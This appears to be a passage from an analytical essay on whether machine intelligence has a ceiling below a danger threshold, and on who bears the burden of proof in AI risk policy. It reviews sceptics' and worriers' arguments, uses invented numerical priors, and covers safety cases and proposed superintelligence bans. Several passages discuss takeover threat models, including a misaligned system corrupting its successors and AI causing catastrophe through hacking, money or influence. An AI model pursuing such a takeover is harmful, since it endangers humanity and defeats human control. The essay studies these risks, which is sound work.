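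The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam used this against the intelligence explosion in two guest posts on Charlie Stross's blog. His example was computational chemistry. The computing power a dollar buys has grown trillions of times since the 1950s, but the field is still hard because even its fastest and least accurate methods need computation that grows as the square of the problem's size. Naam suspected that designing minds is like that too. *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears* (Hertling, 2014) called both posts excellent but disagreed with them.

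He supposes that designing a mind of intelligence I takes I² units of work, and that a mind of intelligence I can do I units. A team of intelligence 1 builds an AI of intelligence 2. The AI can do 2 units of work, so the best mind it can design has I² = 2, which gives I = √2, or about 1.41. That is about 70 per cent of the AI's own intelligence. Each AI would design one less intelligent than itself.

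But by the same rule, the team could do only 1 unit of work, so it could not have built an AI of intelligence 2. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* raises a different difficulty: an AI can always "design" a mind exactly as intelligent as itself by copying its own files.

Naam's second post uses a better set-up, in which a mind of intelligence 1 can build one of intelligence 2. If difficulty still grows as the square of intelligence, the natural reading is that each unit of intelligence can handle four units of difficulty. The AI of intelligence 2 can then handle 8, so its successor has intelligence √8, or 2.83, 41 per cent more than its designer. The next has 3.36, the one after that 3.67, and the sequence approaches 4 without reaching it.

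That is a real ceiling, at four times the ability of the team that started the process, but its height depends on the size of the first step. The limit is the square of that step, so it would be 9 if the team had built an AI with an ability of 3, and 1.21 if it had managed only 1.1. Neither the size of the first step nor the squaring is based on measurement. The model also assumes, as Naam acknowledges, that the amount of computing grows only through the AI's own designs.

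In an interview with Gizmodo, *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity*, he said that he was completely convinced that smarter-than-human machines are possible in principle, and that they are much harder to build and further off than enthusiasts think. His reading of the data in 2026 was again about the pace of progress. He doesn't claim that machines will stop near human level, so the charge of assuming a low ceiling doesn't apply to him. It would apply to someone who used his posts as proof that AI can't become dangerous.

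### Gwern's reply, premise by premise

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, reconstructs the wider argument that complexity will keep AI weak. The argument is that most tasks that matter belong to formally hard classes, and agents can solve such tasks only when they are small. The best agent will therefore solve slightly larger tasks than its rivals do and earn slightly larger rewards, which make little difference in the long run. Gwern thinks every one of these premises is questionable or false.

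The claim about hard classes relies on proofs that usually concern exact answers in the worst case, but people rarely need an exact answer or a worst-case guarantee. Programs regularly solve large travelling salesman problems. One team found an exact solution for 85,900 cities, and by 2007 researchers had a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length. An agent can also change the problem to make it easier, as when a warehouse robot that steers badly follows barcodes on the floor.

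Two agents can face the same growth in difficulty and still differ a lot in what they can do, because complexity classes leave out constant factors such as hardware speed and code quality. An agent can also get more computers. With a million times more computing, it could handle a problem 1,000 times larger if the work grows as the square of the problem's size, and 100 times larger if it grows as the cube. If the work doubles with every added unit, the problem could be only about 20 units larger. Gwern's point about resources is therefore a good reply to Naam's example of squared growth but a poor one for exponential problems, where the reply has to rely on approximation.

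Small advantages can also have large effects. A runner can win a race by a fraction of a second. In Gwern's chess example, which uses ratings from 2016, the program Komodo would have an expected score of 94 per cent per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time. Advantages also build up over time, as they do for an investor who beats the market by 1 per cent a year.

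Gwern's evidence from animals is more interesting but less secure. A mouse has about 284 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human about 113 times as many as a cat. Nobody would say that behaviour improves in proportion, so returns to neurons seem to diminish. Yet humans have remade the planet, so it is hard to dispute that diminishing returns can go along with enormous consequences. But if Grace is right that humans owe their power to what millions of people have worked out and accumulated, neurons explain only part of that power.

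Gwern objects that nobody ever required an intelligence explosion to reach "escape velocity", since wherever the improvements end, they will end above humanity. That last claim is the point in dispute, and the essay doesn't support it well enough. Complexity theory guarantees neither the claim nor its opposite.

The strongest objection to the complexity argument comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes. If efficient computation can't solve some problems, brains plausibly can't solve them either. To defeat humanity, a machine would only need better rules of thumb than ours, which evolution left imperfect. The complexity argument therefore doesn't show that machines can't surpass humans, because the limit applies equally to both.

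### Which series?

Walsh's best-known argument concerns diminishing returns. He imagines gains that halve with each generation, as in the example used against Good's "unquestionably", but with a larger first step, so that the system never gets beyond double its starting intelligence:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answered with the harmonic series, in which the gains also keep shrinking but the total has no upper limit:

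1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … = ∞.

Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, published nearly the same objections to runaway self-improvement a year before Walsh did. Adding up the terms shows how much the two pictures differ in practice.

| Terms added | Walsh | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 2.08 |
| 10 | just under 2 | 2.93 |
| 100 | just under 2 | 5.19 |
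| 12,367 | just under 2 | 10.00 |

The two series start out the same and differ by less than 5 per cent after three terms. Someone who watched the first few generations of a self-improving system, with any noise in the measurements, could not tell which series it was following. Yampolskiy's series passes Walsh's ceiling at the fourth term but takes 12,367 terms to reach ten times the starting level. That is about 3,000 years at one generation every three months, or about 34 years at one a day, so an unbounded series can be harmless in practice if its steps are slow enough.

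Walsh's figure of double also depends on two values that he doesn't defend: the first gain, g, and the ratio of each later gain to the one before, r. The total approaches 1 + g/(1 − r). With g = 0.5, this limit is 2 when r = 0.5, 6 when r = 0.9, and 51 when r = 0.99, and returns diminish in all three cases.

He has evidence that returns diminish. Progress in AI has often been quick at first and hard later, and learning algorithms reach a limit on particular tasks. Average IQ scores, with the periodic rescaling undone, rose only slowly over a century. The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen described a "complexity brake", in which each advance in understanding nature requires more specialised knowledge than the last. But this evidence fits the harmonic series as well as the halving one. Yampolskiy gives even less support for his suggestion that it is "just as possible" that returns will not diminish.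 His reason is that a better system may make better discoveries. Neither of them derives the choice of series, which is the premise in dispute.

More recent versions of this argument express the disagreement as a quantity that researchers could estimate. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* discusses a model in which better software gets more useful work out of the same chips, so those chips can support more software research. If the returns to that research exceed a threshold, each doubling comes faster than the last, until the returns worsen. Below the threshold, each doubling takes longer than the one before, but growth still has no upper limit.

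Walsh didn't think that AI would stop at human level either. In 2016 he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, built mostly by patient human programming. He also called one argument for an intelligence explosion circular. The argument is that human intelligence is a tipping point, because we alone are clever enough to design new intelligence and so start an explosion. Walsh objected that this "supposes its conclusion", since it assumes we are clever enough to start one, which we don't know.

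### Chollet on the surroundings of intelligence

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, comes much closer to claiming that the limit is low. He published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017, and Yudkowsky's reply quotes and answers it passage by passage.

Chollet begins with the no free lunch theorem, according to which no problem-solving algorithm does better than chance when you average over all possible problems. He concludes that general intelligence does not exist, and that humans are specialised in being human just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses.

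Coin tosses show why this doesn't work. Suppose that every possible sequence of heads and tails is equally likely. Then a run of a thousand heads tells you nothing about the next toss, because the sequence that continues with heads is as likely as the one that continues with tails. Any prediction rule that does better than chance on some sequences does correspondingly worse on others. The theorem describes this situation, which is nothing like the world we live in, where a coin that has come up heads a thousand times is probably a trick coin and heads is the better prediction for the next toss.

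Once the world has patterns, some predictors are more general than others. Laplace's rule of succession says that after M heads and N tails, the chance of heads next is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about 67 per cent. The rule can learn any fixed bias, but it can't detect a simple alternating sequence, which a person spots at once. Solomonoff induction is more general than a person. It is an idealised method that considers every pattern a program could generate and favours the simple ones. No real machine could run it in full, but it does show that there is room above human generality, and the theorem doesn't determine how much of that room machines can use.

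Chollet's other main claim is that a mind can't become more intelligent without changes in its body and surroundings, just as you can't raise a factory's output merely by speeding up the conveyor belt. Yudkowsky accepts that any learner needs some experience, but denies that it needs a lot, or decades of it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch in three days of playing against itself, and became much better than the best human players.

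Go favors Yudkowsky's argument, though, because its rules are complete and a computer can play out millions of games, so AlphaGo Zero could easily generate its own experience. Nobody has a simulator like that for cell biology or for the politics of a foreign country. The difficulty of getting experience is a reason to doubt that a general system could do for science what AlphaGo Zero did for Go, although Yudkowsky writes that he sees no strong reason why it couldn't. How strong this reason is will vary from field to field.

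In one passage Chollet does put the ceiling near human ability. He writes that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, "would likely not develop greater capabilities than a smart contemporary human". His reason is that people with exceptional IQs don't have correspondingly exceptional control over their lives. Yudkowsky replies that none of those people had a brain 100 times larger than normal or thought a million times faster. Chollet's inference doesn't beg the question, because someone who fears AI can check how clever people's lives turn out. But it is weak because, like Grace's figures on IQ and income, it compares humans only with other humans. It is weaker still because it assumes a human body, and AI companies don't have to restrict their systems to one.

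Chollet also thinks civilisation is what improves itself. He says science is the nearest thing we have to a self-improving AI, and that its progress has been measurably linear because bottlenecks appear as fast as the tools improve. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), agrees with him that intelligence alone rarely explains who changes history. But Barak thinks science has been accelerating, because each advance supplies tools for the next, and that a larger and faster population of minds would speed up discovery even if those minds were only average.

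Yudkowsky broadly accepts that progress has been linear in recent decades. He blames human bureaucracies, but he offers no evidence for this in the reply. He guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster, with computers but no new physical experiments, progress might be 50 times faster. This allows for large bottlenecks but still leaves an enormous speed-up. Chollet says that brains "were never a significant bottleneck", which commits him to a speed-up near zero.

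Chollet has since stated the case differently, in a post that Alex Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and compares it to the roundness of a ball, which further polishing hardly improves once the ball is nearly round. According to Towell, the ratio is how efficiently a system turns experience into general models, and Chollet believes that humans are already close to the optimum.

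If that is true, it is the premise the sceptics have been missing. But the optimum is Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run, so it is hard to see how anyone could measure our distance from it. Towell cites a human score of about 85 per cent on a set of puzzles that Chollet designed, but that score doesn't show how much less experience an ideal learner would have needed.

Towell's main objection is that people can consider only about seven things at once. Writing 500 variables in a notebook, he says, doesn't enable a person to see a pattern that exists only in all 500 together. He cites AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is a tool that humans made and use, and he does say that people can get most of a machine's advantages from outside tools. That answer is reasonable as long as the tool runs only when instructed, but it doesn't help much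 if the danger comes from an AI system that acts on its own and has the same tools built in.

Chollet also treats speed, memory and recall as separate from the ratio. A machine no better than a person at learning from a given experience could still have a million times more experience, forget none of it and work without rest. An upper bound on the ratio therefore does not limit optimisation power.

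### Deutsch on universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch gives the most principled argument that no mind can be of a higher kind than ours. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that humans can explain anything that can be explained. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In a reply quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch says that if the brain's capacity is a matter of speed and memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries.

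Deutsch's reasoning draws on the theory of computation. A computer is universal if it can run any program, given enough time and memory. All universal computers can compute the same things. Deutsch thinks people are universal in a similar way with respect to explanations. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he responds to the objection that aliens might have special hardware for concepts we lack by saying that such hardware could only be another computer. The same argument applies to machines. Deutsch (2019) uses "people" for both humans and artificial general intelligences because he thinks both would have creativity, culture and morality.

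This argument derives a ceiling, exactly at human level, on what a mind could eventually understand, but it leaves open how long the mind would take. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) compares Deutsch's view to saying that all universal computers are equally capable, even though real ones differ in speed and memory. Suppose that a person and a machine could both reach some explanation in principle. If it takes ten million steps and the person needs an hour for each, the person would need more than 1,100 years without sleep, and so would never finish. A machine that thinks 10,000 times faster, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares arrive at, would finish in about six weeks.

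A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* goes further, arguing that a truly universal machine needs infinite memory, which humans don't have. Limited memory also limits which theories we can entertain, so a difference in the amount of memory becomes a difference in kind. Gwern gives the example of an ant, which could perhaps understand human civilisation if it had galaxies full of notebooks and billions of years. But no such ant will ever exist, and most of the understanding would be in the notebooks.

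Deutsch could answer that people can extend their own speed and memory. If humans got the same extensions as AI systems at the same time, his universality would give some reason to expect humans to keep up. Whether they will get them depends on technology and who controls it, and can't be settled by the theory of computation. He would also have to say what happens in the meantime. A universal mind can be very slow, since by his own account humans spent a very long time using their capacity to think for little except imitation.

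Yampolskiy says that some experts regard human intelligence as special for the same reason that Deutsch does, its link to universal computation, and that they treat it as the level at which self-improvement could take off. The same theory has thus been used to argue both that intelligence is limited to human level and that machines could improve themselves beyond it.

### What is left for the argument for safety

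Several of these arguments count against the view that a single system could improve itself without limit in an afternoon. Hardware takes time to build, gaining experience outside board games takes time and resources, and the returns to research may fall. Hertling thinks that Naam is too pessimistic, but still compares the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, a chain of probabilities that nobody knows precisely enough.

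But doubts about a fast and unlimited explosion don't imply a ceiling below the danger threshold. Ord, whose definition of self-improvement includes cases where the gains soon diminish, thinks the process might be extremely dangerous. It could speed up capabilities development more than safety research or society's ability to respond. One misaligned system could also corrupt every system built after it. A ceiling at twenty times human ability would not prevent either problem.

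It may also be a mistake to assume a single ceiling near a single human level. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI systems will probably be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and will sometimes make errors that few people would make. Whether such systems cross the danger threshold could depend on which skills they are strong or weak in. To show that they won't cross it, a sceptic would have to name the skills that a takeover requires and show that machines can't far exceed people in at least one of them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have at least named two skills, forecasting and persuasion, at which they predict AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people.

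## Are the two assumptions equally unsupported, and who must prove what?

Neither those who assume a high ceiling on machine intelligence nor those who assume a low one have shown where it lies. People who worry about AI usually deny that the two assumptions are equally bad. They argue that a ceiling just above the best humans would be a strange coincidence, and that anyone who believes in one needs better evidence than someone who believes in a higher ceiling.

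They argue that natural selection shaped the human brain to find food and raise children on a small supply of energy, not to reach the highest intelligence that physics allows. Because culture changes much faster than genes, the first species able to build a civilisation will do so long before selection makes it much cleverer, so we should expect it to be near the bottom of the range of minds that could build one. A computer doesn't have to fit inside a skull or run on 20 watts, so the limits on machines have other causes, and there is no particular reason for them to fall in the same place as ours.

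For today's AI systems, though, the causes are partly related. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Fisher and Severini quote in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), points out that where nobody has good information about the desired outcome, AI models have to learn mostly from what people do. He concludes that this "will not lead to better than human performance". If he is right, a ceiling at human level in those fields is unsurprising. But his point covers only models that learn from what people do, in fields where nobody can score the results. Fisher and Severini also acknowledge that the limits of training data may apply to only one kind of model and matter less later.

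Another reply to the coincidence argument is that machines should be compared with human institutions rather than single brains. A single brain may be far below any limit, but governments have satellites, computers and thousands of specialists who check each other's work, and people have spent centuries deliberately improving such tools and methods. A national weather service has much less room to improve its forecasts than one person looking at the sky. This matters for the danger threshold because an AI system would have to defeat institutions as well as individuals. But it doesn't show that the ceiling is at our level. Human institutions haven't reached their own limit, since science and engineering are still advancing, and an AI system could use most of the same tools.

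In some tasks, people are at the ceiling or so close that the difference doesn't matter. Noughts and crosses is one, and Grace's example of forks is nearly another. This is no coincidence, because anyone can reach the ceiling of an easy task, and people invented many of their games and jobs to suit their own abilities. The coincidence argument therefore applies only to tasks that are hard for us, and anyone who uses it has to show that the skills needed for a takeover are also hard for us.

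Even where the argument works, it proves less than the case for risk requires. It would be a coincidence if the ceiling fell in a narrow band just above human ability, or in any other narrow band. But for the safety argument to hold, the ceiling only has to be below the danger threshold. If that threshold is far above human ability, the band between them is wide, and a ceiling within it would not be surprising.

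### How much the prior decides

A calculation shows how much depends on the starting assumptions. Suppose the ceiling on machine capability is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 12 units above the best human, and danger starts at 1 unit. The chance that the ceiling lies above the danger threshold is then 11/12, or about 92 per cent.

Now take a sceptic who first puts half of the probability on there being no headroom at all, and spreads only the other half evenly over the 12 units. For this person the chance is

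1/2 × 11/12 = 11/24,

or about 46 per cent. The two people have seen the same evidence and differ only in their priors.

A third person might think that the chance of the ceiling lying above a given height halves with each additional unit of height. The table compares the three views and adds a case in which danger starts much higher up.

| Prior | Chance that the ceiling is above the threshold, if danger starts at 1 unit | If danger starts at 6 units |
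|---|---|---|
| Even over 12 units | 92% | 50% |
| Half on no headroom, the rest even | 46% | 25% |
| Chance halves with every unit | 50% | 1.6% |

All these numbers are made up, so anyone can get a reassuring or an alarming answer by choosing a prior and a threshold. The even spread, which looks like the neutral choice, gives different answers on different scales. Suppose that each unit stands for a factor of ten, so that the ceiling lies between 1 and a trillion times human capability. Spreading the probability evenly over those multiples, instead of over the units, gives a chance of only about nine in a trillion that the ceiling is below the threshold. Ord finds no agreement on how to assign numbers to intelligence, so nobody can say which scale is right for someone who knows nothing about where the ceiling lies.

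The coincidence argument does help against the sceptic in the second row. Someone who puts half of the probability on a single point needs to explain why the ceiling would be there. Deutsch and Chollet tried to do so, and Acemoglu's remark about training data could serve as another explanation. But the argument doesn't count against the third row, where human ability has no special place. That row is still far less alarming than the first if the threshold is high.

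Evidence can bring the three people closer together. Suppose researchers observe something four times as likely if there is headroom as if there is none. The sceptic's odds on headroom rise from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80 per cent, and their estimate of the chance that the ceiling lies above the 1-unit threshold rises from 46 to 73 per cent. Proof of some headroom in the skills that confer power would raise that estimate to 92 per cent.

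The calculation also treats AI as a single mind. If 100,000 copies of a human-level system could together pass the danger threshold, the sceptic's 50 per cent probability of "no headroom" would not lower the risk.

### What defenders of explosive growth owe

When priors disagree this much, people often try to settle the matter by requiring one side to produce its evidence first. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) places this burden on those who expect an intelligence explosion. He argues against the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. David Chalmers, who defends the hypothesis, discusses the possibility of a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

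Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts that their growth could keep accelerating long enough to take them so far past it. He calls this an extraordinary claim, meaning one with a low prior probability, and thinks it needs correspondingly strong evidence. In his view, defenders must do more than show that such growth is physically possible, and until they do, he recommends "low credence" in the hypothesis. In the working-paper version of the article, Thorstad (2022) had recommended "very low credence".

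He gives four more reasons for doubt.

- Good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back: the easy fish go first. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s it produced fewer than one.
- A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of the work in an algorithm speeds up without limit and the last tenth doesn't speed up at all, the algorithm runs only ten times faster.
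- Physical constraints build up. The best chips have transistors only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, new chip plants cost billions of dollars, and circuits overheat if engineers push too much energy through them.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware beneath it. The best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing has produced roughly linear gains in performance.

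Thorstad then argues that the best-known defences don't overcome these doubts. Chalmers supposes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that a relatively small difference between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, a computer in one case and nothing of importance in the other. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been cleverer than him but unable to design a computer.

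In his model of explosive growth, Bostrom assumes that a system becomes easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent. He supports this with Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, assuming that the effort behind it stayed roughly constant. But Thorstad shows from economic research that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

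This is a strong criticism of Bostrom's model, but the same figures can support a reply. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies hardware capacity by about three million. The chip industry achieved this with an 18-fold increase in research effort, even though ideas were becoming harder to find throughout. If AI systems can do research, a company could increase its research effort by much more than 18 times by running more of them. Thorstad could answer that the copies would still have to wait for chip plants, and that three million times the hardware is not three million times the intelligence. Both answers are fair, but they rely on bottlenecks and on the weak link between hardware and intelligence, so falling research productivity is not enough by itself to support the criticism.

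Thorstad's evidence from games depends on the choice of scale. The Elo system rates chess players so that every 400 points multiply the stronger player's odds of winning by ten. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in those odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and says that nobody has. The odds of beating a fixed opponent are one candidate, at least within chess. He could reasonably ask what those odds have to do with general intelligence, but the same question applies to Elo points.

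The speed-up that Thorstad's argument allows could still be dangerous. In his example of a bottleneck, AI progress still accelerates tenfold, and Ord warned that even a tenfold acceleration would bring many of the dangers of an explosion. Thorstad's use of population history to show that rapid growth flattens out has a similar problem. A famous model from 1960 predicted that the number of people on Earth would reach infinity by 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. That is still almost seven times the 1.6 billion people alive in 1900. If machine capability leveled off at seven times the human level, Thorstad would be right that there was no explosion, but humanity might still be in danger.

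Most of Thorstad's paper is about the shape of growth, but the argument for risk reconstructed earlier needs only a ceiling above the danger threshold. He commends Carlsmith and others for no longer relying on an intelligence explosion, but thinks they then have other things to explain. Slower progress gives rivals time to compete with any one system and humanity time to react. Systems without extraordinary powers would have to cause a catastrophe by more ordinary means, such as hacking, money and social influence, and he finds no detailed account of how they would do it. He points out that even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. He is asking for evidence about the danger threshold, and those who argue for risk do have to provide it.

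### Why a failed proof proves nothing about the other side

Suppose Thorstad is right to doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion, and we give it a probability of 2 per cent. The remaining 98 per cent includes futures in which machines improve gradually and pass the danger threshold after thirty years of ordinary research. If those futures account for half of the 98 per cent, the probability that the ceiling lies above the threshold is at least 49 per cent. Someone who concludes that AI will stay below the threshold because nobody has shown that there will be an explosion is arguing from ignorance, a fallacy that Walton distinguished from begging the question. Thorstad doesn't argue this way, and he says explicitly that his reasons for doubt don't make an explosion physically impossible.

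The other side can make the same mistake. The fact that nobody has shown the ceiling on machine intelligence is low does not support the claim that it is high.

Fisher and Severini think that both camps rely on beliefs about history and technology that science can't prove. They call people who expect AI to change society profoundly, for good or ill, transformationalists, and those who doubt it skeptics. Among the skeptics, they examine Theodore Modis, who fits historical trends with S-curves, which have a built-in ceiling. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of the population. In the United States it is now about 92 per cent and still rising. His estimate of the ceiling was wrong even though everyone knew in advance that it couldn't be above 100 per cent. Fisher and Severini object that, when applied to history as a whole, the method "assumes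 what it tries to explain".

They nevertheless place the heavier burden of proof on the transformationalists. They write that anyone who believes human-level AI is on the way has to argue that intelligence without biology is feasible and recognisable, that history will keep following the same patterns, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. This asks too much of someone who argues only for catastrophic risk, because steady linear progress would be enough for that argument.

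Their distinction between weak and strong skeptics is more useful for deciding who must prove what. Weak skeptics, such as Modis, offer a rival prediction, while strong skeptics deny that anyone can make meaningful long-run predictions about technology. Strong skeptics have less to prove, but they can't then argue for safety, because that argument needs a prediction about where progress will stop. Whoever makes a claim must support it, and this applies to both "the ceiling is above the threshold" and "the ceiling is below the threshold". The only position that needs little evidence is "we don't know".

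### Deciding under doubt

"We don't know" is a reasonable belief, but it doesn't settle what anyone should do. An AI company still has to decide whether to start its next training run, and a government has to decide whether to permit it. The practical burden of proof is the duty to give reasons before acting, or before stopping someone else from acting. It can fall on a different party from the epistemic burden, because it depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. For example, an engineer who finds a crack in a bridge may close the bridge without believing that it will collapse.

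A calculation of expected loss makes the difference clear. Suppose that a project brings a benefit of 10, and that with probability p it also causes a loss of 1,000. On average the project is worth

10 − 1,000p,

which is zero when p is 1 per cent. If the risk is any higher than that, the project does more harm than good on average. A developer who believes that disaster is very unlikely, with a probability of 3 per cent, should still hold back.

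Suppose that if the ceiling lies above the threshold, there is a 10 per cent chance that developers reach the threshold and that the result is a catastrophe. The two priors that gave 92 and 46 per cent then lead to an overall risk of 9.2 per cent for the first person and 4.6 per cent for the sceptic. Both figures are well above 1 per cent, so neither person should go ahead, although they disagree by a factor of two about the ceiling. With these stakes, the sceptic would need to be more than 90 per cent sure that the ceiling is below the threshold to go ahead because of limits on machine intelligence. But if the 10 per cent chance were 1 per cent, both people should go ahead. Their disagreement about the ceiling changes the decision only if the chance is somewhere between 1 and 10 per cent.

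These numbers are invented, as nobody has measured the loss, the benefit or the probability. Changing them changes the break-even probability, which is 10 per cent if the loss is 100, and 50 per cent if AI would bring a benefit of 500 against a loss of 1,000. Nobody can therefore claim to have calculated the right policy from them. We still need to compare the stakes, because a developer who goes ahead is also acting on a view of them, usually an unstated one.

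Very large losses cause a worse problem. If we count all the people who might live in the future, the loss could be a billion where the benefit is 10. The break-even probability is then one in a hundred million. At that level, almost any frightening story would be a reason to stop almost any project, since nobody can show that its probability is lower. The same method can also support the opposite conclusion. Perhaps there is a one in a hundred million chance that only a superintelligence could save us from some other disaster, in which case delay also has an enormous expected loss. The calculation is useless when two tiny, unmeasurable probabilities point in opposite directions. This objection defeats people who argue only that catastrophe isn't impossible. It has much less force against Carlsmith, who gave reasons for an estimate of around 5 per cent, a level of risk that people routinely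 insure against.

Delay also has ordinary drawbacks. Patients may die of diseases that a more capable AI system would have helped to cure, and money spent on preventing an AI catastrophe can't be spent on relieving extreme poverty. Thorstad adds that if powerful systems are far off, safety research on today's technology may be irrelevant to them, and later generations will be richer and better informed when they take up the problem.

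Delay is an option besides building advanced AI now or never building it, and its value depends on how much it reduces the risk. A one-year delay that loses 1 of the 10 units of benefit is well worth having if the year's safety work cuts the risk from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent, which saves 5 units on average. It isn't worth having if the work cuts the risk only to 1.95 per cent, which saves half a unit. The same goes for a ban that one company obeys while its rivals carry on. People who favour restrictions therefore have to show that the restrictions would reduce the risk, which is a separate claim from saying that the risk is high.

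### Where institutions now put the burden

The clearest attempt to put the practical burden of proof on developers is the Statement on Superintelligence. The non-profit Future of Life Institute released it on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

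Signatories describe the statement differently. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Both descriptions fit, because development would stop by default and the people who want it to go ahead would have to convince scientists and the public. In the institute's own poll, 64 per cent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

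A person could sign the Statement without having a view on the limits of machine intelligence. If machines can't get far beyond human ability, a prohibition on superintelligence forbids something nobody could build, and its only drawbacks are the burden of enforcement and the useful research it deters. Someone who doubts that machines can get that far therefore has less to lose from the Statement than an optimist who thinks superintelligence is possible and will be good for us. But the Statement concerns systems that outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, so it wouldn't cover 100,000 copies of a human-level system.

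How hard this burden is to meet depends on the standard of proof. If developers had to prove safety mathematically, the prohibition might never end. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary intelligent machine is under control, because such a method would also solve the halting problem, the provably unsolvable task of determining whether any given program ever stops. Fox (2024) counters in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that such decisions are not necessarily impossible, but he still calls certainty "a tremendously high bar". Even if Alfonseca and colleagues were right that no method works for every machine, a developer needs to show only that one machine is safe.

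Other industries ask for something weaker than proof. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using safety cases for AI, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. A developer could use one to argue that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe. That argument would infer safety from limited capability, but it would be much easier to support than a claim about every system anyone will ever build, because it would cover one system that testers can examine.

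OpenAI has since proposed to apply the idea to training. In August 2026, after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, it was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence that the model's goals would be acceptable, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). (In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and developers reward the attempts that succeed.) On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such run at the frontier. The company aspires to make these documents meet the standard of safety cases, but doubts that they can be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

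Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review process OpenAI wants. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it, and the team has to respond. A group of senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then reviews the case, and the training run can continue only if none of them vetoes it.

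All of these reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wasn't sure the plan would be enough, but thought it would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI followed through. In November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

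At the end of that month, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also called for limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. Society could raise these limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits would be unnecessary if machines stopped near human level by themselves, so OpenAI evidently doesn't expect them to. This is weak evidence about the real ceiling, since the company has a commercial interest in people believing that its technology could become that powerful.

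### The case for the opposite burden

Many people would instead put the burden of proof on those who want a restriction, because in a free society people may do what nobody has good reason to forbid. No inventor could have shown in advance that electricity or the internet would be safe, and a rule requiring such proof would have prevented both. Restrictions can also serve the companies that already dominate a market. Fisher and Severini report that the investor Marc Andreessen suspects some executives who warn about AI of wanting regulation in order to create a cartel, protected from new firms and open-source competition.

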